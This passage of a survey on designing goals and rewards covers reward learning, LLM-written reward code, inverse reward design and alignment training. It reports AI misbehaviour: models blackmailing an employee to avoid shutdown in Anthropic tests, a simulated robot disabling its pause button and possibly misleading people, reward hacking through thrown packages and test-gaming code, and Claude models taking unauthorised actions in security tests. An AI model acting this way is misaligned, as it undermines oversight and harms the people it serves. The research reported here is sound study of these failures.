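A goal's form also affects how much work it takes to find good behaviour. Markov reward suits dynamic programming because the value of a state depends only on what can happen next. In an environment without randomness:

V(s) = max_a [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. In the maze with −1 per step, working backwards from the exit in this way gives the left corridor its value of −2.71, and each calculation reuses the result of the previous one. An environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but one pass through the states compares only 60 actions. Repeated passes converge on the best policy.

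This method would not work with the bonus for visiting the far corner before the exit, because the same place would have two values, depending on whether the agent had already visited the corner.

Abel and Ho suggest that researchers arguably chose the usual way of combining rewards because it makes value easy to compute. Average reward, an alternative, is known to be harder to work with. They also give an everyday example of two goals that mean nearly the same thing, though one is easier to plan for. Someone who wants to eat out less could aim to cook at home more, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

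Temporal logic can be much harder to learn from. Yang, Littman and Carbin found in 2021 that learning from temporal-logic goals is intractable in general. To see why, suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever, and its goal is that the door eventually opens. In the left room, the door has a one-in-a-million chance of opening at each step, so it is certain to open eventually. In the right room, it never opens.

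If the robot practises for 1,000 steps in each room, it will almost certainly see neither door open. It will then have to guess, and if it guesses wrong it will fail completely. With more practice it wouldn't have to guess about these two rooms, but no fixed amount is enough for every building, because some building could have a door that opens too rarely for the robot to see it happen.

With a discounted reward of 1 for the door opening and γ = 0.9, the left room has a value of only about 0.00001, so a robot that guesses wrong loses almost nothing. A formula with a deadline also avoids the problem. If the door has to open within 100 steps, a robot in the left room succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so it loses little by choosing the right-hand room instead. The designer can also keep the original formula if they know, for example, that every door that can open has at least a 0.1% chance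 of opening at each step. Then 10,000 steps in each room will almost always show whether its door can open.

Temporal logic treats a tiny chance and a large one equally over unlimited time. This lets it express goals that discounted reward can't, but also makes those goals hard to learn.

### Goals that determine what an agent can ignore

An agent has less to learn if it can treat many situations as the same. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the goal should determine the states, whereas designers usually choose the states first and then attach rewards to them. In their example, someone can walk to a park by six routes. The routes are equivalent if the person only wants to get there, but if they also want a coffee on the way, they need to distinguish the routes that pass their favourite café from those that don't.

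Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Distributions that are ranked equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Abel and Ho make a similar point about a person's model of the world. A driver planning a route can leave out the bike paths because they never affect which route is best.

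Real agents can't detect small differences in the chance of success. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, therefore treat two policies as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a tolerance ε. This rule doesn't always divide policies into separate groups. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a 50% chance is equivalent to 58%, and 58% to 66%, but 50% is not equivalent to 66%. They avoid this problem in their worked example by using fixed cut-offs.

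They also consider an agent that can change its policy only a little at a time, measured by how far the new behaviour diverges statistically from the old. If this limit puts a telic state out of reach, their algorithm adds an intermediate state to the goal, ranked above the agent's usual behaviour and below the state it can't yet reach. In their simulation, an agent moves along a line and tries to end up in one region and avoid another. When the desired region moved out of range, the algorithm added an intermediate target that the agent could reach first.

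Amir and colleagues predict that agents built this way would learn long sequences faster than agents that learn from reward, because the goal would determine what to remember. A rat that must visit several places in order, within set times, would need to keep track of only those visits. The prediction depends on the agent already having a detailed representation of its goal, which a reward learner lacks.

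### Language models that write reward code

Language models can now do much of the search for a reward function. An early system, Eureka (2023), uses a language model to write several reward functions as code and trains an agent on each. It keeps the best and gives the model statistics from the training so that the model can write improved versions. Lee and colleagues point out that these statistics don't show what the agent did. In one of their tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot got the package there by throwing it.

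Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), divides the instruction into parts and gives a model videos of each trained agent. The model scores each part, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code. When the robot was pushing the package with its torso, RDA changed the code so that moving the package gave no reward unless both hands were touching it. It multiplies the reward for movement by the lower of the two hands' contact readings, much as the Boolean task algebra uses the lower of two rewards to mean "and". The robot was already delivering the package every time in an early round, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over later rounds.

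Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms and four tasks for a humanoid robot. "Alignment" in the table is a rating of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward written by | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
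| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The benchmarks' own checks determined whether a task had succeeded, but language models gave the alignment scores. GPT-5 evaluated the videos during RDA's search, and GPT-4.1 gave the final ratings. RDA therefore selected rewards that scored well with a model similar to the final rater, while Eureka did not, which may explain part of the gap. This similarity can't explain the whole gap, since a robot that throws a package has plainly not followed an instruction to push it. The search also takes a lot of training. For each tabletop task, RDA tries four rewards in each of five rounds and trains for 50 million steps per reward, or a billion steps in total.

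ROOT, the system that Sadikoglu and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps a record of every attempt, including the code, the trained agent and a model's observations from the videos. It can return to an earlier reward if later changes make things worse. Sadikoglu and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of movement by simulated robots, such as a dog-like robot trotting and a four-legged "ant" crawling sideways like a crab. On three of these tasks, removing access to earlier attempts reduced the system's average accuracy from 51% to 11%.

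Sadikoglu and colleagues used different judges for the search and the final evaluation. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos during the search, and a panel of three other models then rated the chosen agents from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, against 3.56 for the best of the five earlier systems. They also used the simulator's data to calculate how accurately the robots moved, and asked people to compare pairs of videos on three tasks. Leaving out ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a much smaller advantage than one might expect from the models' ratings. The reported error ranges come from rerunning the same chosen agent, so they don't show how reliably a new search would find an equally good reward.

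The measures sometimes disagreed. On the crab crawl, the panel gave ROOT 4.44 and an earlier system, Text2Reward, 2.72, but ROOT's coordination was 48% and Text2Reward's was 65%. People's preferences supported the panel in that case. On the trot, the panel gave 3.94 to a robot trained with another system, LAPP, although the robot scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, speed, coordination and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that model ratings alone can't establish that a robot is moving correctly. A search scored only by those ratings could have treated LAPP's robot as a fairly good trotter.

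## Working out a formal objective from what people want

Searching for a better reward requires a measure of success that the designer trusts, and often nobody has one. On the goal-design view, the designer can still write down an objective, but it is a draft that probably contains mistakes, and someone has to infer from it what the designer wanted.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer with limited abilities, who can't foresee every situation the agent will meet. Earlier research on reward design had mostly assumed that the designer knows what they want and that the agent has limited abilities.

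### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that treats the reward it is given as evidence about the true reward, and interprets that evidence in light of the training environment where the designer tried the reward out. They compare this to conversation. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

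Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote for features such as types of terrain, and w the weights that capture what the designer wants. The robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V_w(w̃))

Here V_w(w̃) is how well a robot trained on w̃ does in the training environment, as measured by w, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w.

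Suppose the draft objective gives +1 for reaching a target, +0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass, as in some of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments. In training, the robot can reach the target by crossing either five squares of dirt or five squares of grass, and it crosses the dirt because that route scores higher under the draft.

The robot initially assigns equal probability to two possible true weights for grass, −0.2 and +0.3. The dirt route is worth 1.5 in both cases. The grass route is worth 0 to a designer who dislikes grass and 2.5 to one who likes it. For simplicity, suppose the designer could write only two drafts, one for each route, and that β = 2. A designer who dislikes grass would write the dirt draft with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰), or 95%. One who likes grass would write it with probability e³/(e³ + e⁵), or 12%. Given the dirt draft, the robot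 therefore assigns a probability of 89% to the designer disliking grass.

The robot learns nothing about lava, because there was none in training. The true weight for lava doesn't affect the value of either route, so every candidate weight explains the draft equally well. The draft gives lava a weight of zero only because the designer never thought of it.

### Planning when the candidates disagree

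Now the robot leaves the training environment and finds lava on its path. It can cross four squares of dirt and one of lava, or go around over four squares of dirt and two of grass. Take the weight of −0.2 for grass as settled, and suppose that three weights for lava are equally likely:

| True weight for lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
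| Average | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A robot that takes the draft literally drives through the lava, and so does one that maximises the average over the candidates, even though it represents its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which takes it around the lava.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot sensitive to otherwise harmless changes in the reward. Suppose both routes are scored relative to the lava route under each candidate reward. The lava route is then worth 0 whatever lava's true weight, while the detour is worth −1.4, −0.4 or +0.6. The detour's worst case is now below 0, so the robot drives through the lava, although the two routes rank the same as before under each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Measuring rewards relative to average behaviour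 in training worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The same question arises when developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) finds that a standard Bayesian treatment of uncertainty about that reward raises the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain, so a system can become bolder because it is uncertain about its goal. The method replaces the uncertain reward r with β log E[e^(r/β)], where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1, an answer equally likely to deserve 0 or −2 scores −0.57, so it beats an answer that certainly deserves −1.

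### Where inverse reward design falls short

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in simulated grids. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids were 5% lava. A robot using the method avoided lava more often than one that followed the draft objective literally. It did so even when it saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers and had no built-in lava detector. All the robots did worse when the designer rewarded the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

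A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good. If the strange terrain in the table were gold, with a weight of +1, the robot would still take the detour and get 1.0 instead of 2.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what it should ask the designer. They also acknowledge that their rewards are simple weighted sums, that the true reward must be close to one of the candidates, and that real designers may make systematic mistakes. The experiments involved no human designers.

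*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an assistant needs to ask a question. Alice wants the assistant to book cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 direct flight, the best available, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best, not whether Alice would rather save money or sleep.

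Mindermann and colleagues' system asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. Optimizing one leads to a $6 overnight flight, and optimizing the other leads to an $8 daytime flight. She would buy neither, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the system picked the questions at random.

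*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and treats each reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Writing a reward for a single environment is easier because the designer has fewer situations to think about at once.

All these methods need a draft that already works somewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also covers drafts that fail in training. For example, rewarding self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic can lead them to block highway on-ramps. The method keeps the draft and learns a correction to add to it. A person compares the agent's behaviour under the current reward with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use.

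When the draft reward agrees with the person's choice, the method is designed to leave the rewards unchanged. When they disagree, it favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising the reward for the preferred one, because designers' mistakes usually make bad behaviour look too good. On a set of tasks known to produce such failures, repairing the draft took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent to do well under every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, without trying to find the true reward itself.

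### From a task in words to a weighted score

A designer who has no draft can build one in stages. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a procedure for people with no training in reinforcement learning:

1. **Find the fundamental objectives.** The designer lists everything the task should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters. For a car, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both turn out to be about cost, while "avoid traffic" is about time.
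2. **Choose measurable outcomes.** Time becomes the length of the trip in seconds, and cost becomes dollars. Collisions are harder to measure in advance, so Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a stand-in.
3. **Drop redundant outcomes.** The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that accounts for all of them.
4. **Set the weights.** The designer answers questions about which of two imaginary trips is better.

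To see how the third stage works, suppose a taxi company cares about passengers' comfort and wear on the brakes. Surveying passengers costs 5 units and inspecting brakes costs 3. Harsh braking is the only cause of both discomfort and wear, and a sensor that measures it costs 1. An outcome is covered if the reward includes it or if all its causes are covered, so the sensor alone is enough. If a hot cabin also makes passengers uncomfortable, and a thermometer costs 2, the cheapest set is the sensor and the thermometer. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest set is equivalent to a standard problem that computers can solve quickly, which is to find the links with the smallest total weight that must be removed to split a network in two.

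To find the weights, suppose only time and money are left, and a designer values an hour at somewhere between $0 and $60. The first question is whether they would rather save 20 minutes or $10, which shows whether they value an hour at more than $30. Each answer halves the range, so six questions narrow it to less than a dollar. With n outcomes, the number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ depends mainly on the precision the designer wants.

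Shi and Knox guarantee that the selected set has the lowest cost for the given graph, that some weights always fit all the answers, and that the number of questions stays within this bound. They don't guarantee that the list of objectives is complete or that peak acceleration is a good stand-in for collisions. The causal stage can also lose information. If discomfort rises with the square of braking force, a weighted sum that includes only braking force will penalize one violent stop too little.

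The guarantee about the weights also depends on reliable answers. Suppose a designer who values an hour at $40 makes a mistake on the first question and takes the $10. The range becomes $0 to $30, and no later answer can widen it to include $40. The answers never contradict one another, so nothing alerts the designer to the mistake. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it isn't known how often people would make such mistakes.

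### Comparing futures that nobody has simulated

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses language models for much of the work of turning what people want into a formal objective. EARS is meant for tasks where trying out a policy is slow or dangerous, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic.

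One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task, decide which objectives the agent could measure, and write a small program to calculate each one. For the pandemic, the objectives might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and the hospitals' capacity. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each measure could reach.

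EARS then generates hypothetical futures by picking random totals within those ranges. It asks a person or another model to choose between two futures that differ in at most two measures, such as one with fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and one with more cases under looser rules. It picks the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights still being considered, and uses the answers to set the weights. Some of these futures may be impossible, but a preference between them can still show how much someone cares about each measure.

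The experiments covered pandemic rules, insulin doses for people with diabetes and self-driving cars on a highway, with two "true" rewards for each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward by how similarly it and the true reward ranked 500 courses of events, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the most practical test, a language model read a description of the kind a careful person might write. It either wrote the reward itself, as in the systems that generate reward code, or answered EARS's questions:

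| Task and what the true reward emphasises | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: low health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

EARS did worse than direct writing on a traffic reward that also counted safe distances. Even with a much more detailed description based on the true reward's code, it scored only 0.20 on that reward. It scored 0.32 on a pandemic reward that also penalised tightening the rules when infections were low.

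A more detailed description of the objective didn't reliably help a model that wrote the reward directly. For the insulin reward about health risks, the model scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the very detailed one. Each score averages only three runs that varied a lot, so the differences mean little, but all three are far below the 0.84 that EARS achieved with the detailed description. The model apparently understood the objective well enough to compare outcomes, but not to choose the right numbers.

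The measures used to express the goal mattered too. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the discussion and used the agent's raw observations as the measures, the scores on the two insulin rewards fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. These experiments used simulated answers based on the true reward. To answer questions about imaginary futures, the researchers fitted a model to the same 500 courses of events they later used for scoring, which may have inflated the scores for EARS. The results in the table don't have this problem, because a language model gave the answers.

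No people took part in the experiments, so it is unclear whether people can give sensible answers about futures that couldn't happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train agents on the learned rewards, because training was too expensive. A high score means that two rewards agree about typical behaviour. A strong optimiser can still find a case where they disagree, as it did with the maze robot, whose reward agreed with its designer's wishes on all but one of 100,000 plans.

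### An objective built from requirements

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that makes people better able to achieve whatever goals they might have. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them, so they don't try to find out what a person wants. They begin with requirements that a measure of power should meet and work out which formulas meet them.

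For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the chance that they achieve it, reduced if it takes a long time. The robot predicts this chance from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The requirements for combining these chances into one person's power include:

- Every goal on the list counts equally.
- Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing.
- Being sure of a few goals is better than having a small chance of many.
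- If two parts of life don't affect each other, the person's power in each adds up.

Together with a few technical conditions, these requirements lead to:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Here ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose freely among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. A person who can choose one of four meals and one of eight films has 2 + 3 = 5 bits. With ζ = 2, someone with a 50% chance of achieving each of four goals has 0 bits, while someone certain to achieve either of two has 1 bit.

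The power of everyone together is:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one of them has no choices, P can't rise above 0, however much power the other has. Similar formulas combine P over time and over uncertain futures, and favour power that is steady and predictable.

The requirements don't fully determine the formulas. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula for C, which they call a pragmatic choice. For time and uncertainty, their requirements allow three kinds of formula, and they picked the kind that discourages unevenness. They also have the robot favour actions that score well without always taking the best one, since the measure will almost certainly miss something important about power.

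They then calculate what such a robot would do in simple situations. It would limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. The best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b is how reliably the person picks what they want, which gives 19 options for b = 3 and ζ = 2. The robot would also ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and care only slightly about delay, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right result from about 89% to 96%.

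The robot's response to shutdown is more troubling. Suppose a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. Pausing the robot would lower that person's power, but being able to pause it is itself a kind of power, so the robot leaves the pause button working if people are unlikely to use it. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, the robot disables the button once the chance of a pause at each step exceeds about 1 in 11. It usually disables a button that would destroy it. Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them to coordinate. They aren't sure these effects are bad, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But people most need a pause button when the robot's model of them is wrong, and the robot uses that model to decide whether to leave the button working.

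### One goal listed eight times

Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that the result depends on how someone writes the list of goals, because some goals may appear in many more variants than others or be much broader.

Suppose the robot can unlock one of two rooms. In the kitchen, a person could cook a meal or bake bread. In the music room, they could play the piano or the drums. Each room offers two goals the person is certain to achieve, worth 1 bit, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Then someone replaces "play the piano" with eight entries, one for each piece the person knows. The music room now offers nine goals, or 3.17 bits, and the robot will tend to unlock it. The replacement changes only how the goals are written down, because the person could already play all eight pieces.

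The requirements themselves produce this result. Adding unreachable goals to the list makes no difference, but every reachable goal on it counts equally, even if it nearly duplicates another. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals, which could easily produce more entries for activities that people write about in detail.

One remedy Heitzig and Potham offer is to drop the separate list of goals and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. The robot's model of the world then determines the list. But if the model distinguishes between piano pieces and not between meals, the music room again scores higher. Heitzig and Potham also say that the choice of how detailed to make the model could cause failure.

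### What each method takes as given

Abel and Ho ask whether a theory of goals should begin with a goal's form or its meaning. The methods for learning rewards begin with a form, usually a weighted sum, and look for weights that match what someone prefers. Heitzig and Potham begin with conditions on which situations should count as better and derive the form from them. Both approaches still rely on something that the method itself doesn't check:

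| Method | What it works out | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The true rewards that could explain a draft | The features, and a draft that works in training |
| Reward repair | A correction to a draft | A reference policy and a person's comparisons |
| Shi and Knox's framework | The reward terms and their weights | Good stand-ins, a correct causal graph and reliable answers |
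| EARS | The measures and their weights | A description or comparisons, and plausible ranges |
| Human empowerment | How much power people have | The possible goals, a model of people and the requirements |

A method can get much more information from what it takes as given than from the answers it collects. An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit, so the 2,000 simulated comparisons in one version of EARS carried at most 2,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues, who also consider rewards learned from comparisons, estimate that a designer might need to convey terabytes. EARS can work with so few answers because the language models have already reduced the goal to a handful of measures. If the models leave out something that matters, the comparisons won't reveal it, because the imagined futures in each pair differ only in the measures already on the list.

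## Objectives written in ordinary language for trained models

A designer who writes an objective in English doesn't have to choose a list of measures first. The objective "Be honest with customers", for example, applies to situations that nobody thought to measure. But English has no fixed rule for turning a sentence into a ranking of policies, so the ranking depends on how the model has learned to use language.

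Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, have made such objectives practical. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and its developer then trains it to act as an assistant. Suppose a company wants a coding assistant whose programs work on every input. It can convey this in several ways:

- **A prompt.** The company puts an instruction at the start of every conversation, and the model reads it along with the user's request. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same. The instruction therefore has no effect on a conversation that leaves it out.
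- **A written code of conduct.** Anthropic's constitution for Claude is an example. A developer can train a model on documents about the code, or use the code to write and grade examples.
- **Examples.** The company collects programming problems with good solutions. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the words of those solutions more probable.
- **A training reward.** The model writes its own solutions, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score might be 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Where no program can score the answers, developers often use a second model trained on people's comparisons.

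These methods overlap because every example and every scored answer follows a prompt. A model could therefore learn to do something always, or only after similar prompts.

### What the designer wrote and what the system learned

The specified goal is the one the designer wrote down, and the learned goal is the one the trained system pursues. The two can differ even when the designer specified the right goal. In an early experiment, published by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, agents learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

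The agents could still jump over obstacles, but they used their skills to reach the end instead of the coin. During training, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have ranked their behaviour in the same way, so the score did not favour learning one goal over the other. Moving the coin around during training would have helped, but rewriting the reward would not, because it already described what the researchers wanted.

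### Teaching the action or the reasons

Language models can face the same problem in situations their training didn't cover. Anthropic had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. The model learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

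Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to train out this behaviour. They used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic pretrained both models before publishing the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

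The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests, after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the model resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
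| More cases with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To produce the answers with more reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from the answers alone.

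The model resists temptation in every example, with or without the extra reasoning, so the two sets are equivalent if judged only by its actions. Yet training on the set without the extra reasoning left five times as much misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they gave every set the same number of examples. But a language model trains on all the words in an answer, so the two sets trained it to write different things. The answers with more reasoning might also have helped for some other reason, such as being clearer. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their findings.

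The advice data looks much less like the tests. The user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, while the model only gives advice. To create these conversations, Claude wrote a scenario and an answer, then reread both alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the answer to fit it better. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the rate with no extra training. The improvement therefore came mostly from the content of the answers rather than from practice at giving advice.

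Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. Training on a test also makes it less useful for warning developers of misbehaviour.

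### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

To change those expectations, the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail. A large mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. (This rate is for the blackmail test alone and isn't comparable with the averages in the table.) Some of the stories describe a character's thoughts while it sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov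 and colleagues don't know whether the stories' mental health theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on chats that had nearly the same content. They turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the text. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to picking up facts from documents, but if it trains on chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts, it may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

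A model could learn to recite a code of conduct without following it, but in these experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also did better on the open-ended questions and the blackmail test. Still, even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it had not fully taken on the character the documents describe.

The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the benefits would last if the rewards encouraged cheating.

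### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic employee was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This partly agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on test-like cases had narrow effects, but that training on advice, documents and stories had broader ones. Their main experiments used older and smaller models than those Lindsey discusses, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales.

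Incidents that came to light between the two publications support Lindsey's caution. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. It blames the incidents partly on poor operational security, and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

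There is also evidence that training can carry over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure these failures, and Lindsey's concern about character also covers failures that have no benchmark.

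### The same answers under a different instruction

Two teams working at the same time found a more direct way to test whether the form of an objective matters. They kept the answers in the training data the same and changed only the instruction before them. Their technique, inoculation prompting, is to request the unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They then asked it unrelated questions without any special instruction:

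| Instruction during training | Language afterwards | Capital letters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses" | Spanish | Almost never |

In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When training included no instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish instruction came before the Spanish answers, the model later answered in French.

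The technique also works on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to write insecure code sometimes start to express hostile views about people. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples nearly eliminated the hostility, though the models still learned to write insecure code. A prompt that described a coding assistant in similar words but didn't mention errors did not help.

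The other paper called *Inoculation Prompting* is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that cheat by returning the answer the visible test expects and fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples.

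They also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in the language C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use can't by itself explain the results.

Both teams trained only on examples. For training with rewards, they cite Azarbal and colleagues, who varied the instructions during reinforcement learning. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues found that the technique can reduce exploitation of badly specified rewards.

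### Why the instruction might matter

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model chooses only between Spanish and English. Let p be the probability it gives to Spanish, and z the model's internal score in favour of Spanish. Training on a Spanish answer raises log p, and the strength of its push on z is:

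d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

If the model gives Spanish a 1% chance without the instruction, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 95%, the push is only 0.05, about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't change the probability of capital letters, so the push towards them stays the same.

Kutasov and colleagues made an observation that fits this explanation. They put an instruction to be ruthless in front of examples of good behaviour. The instruction makes good behaviour less likely, so the model has more to learn from each example, and training with the instruction reduced misbehaviour more than training without it.

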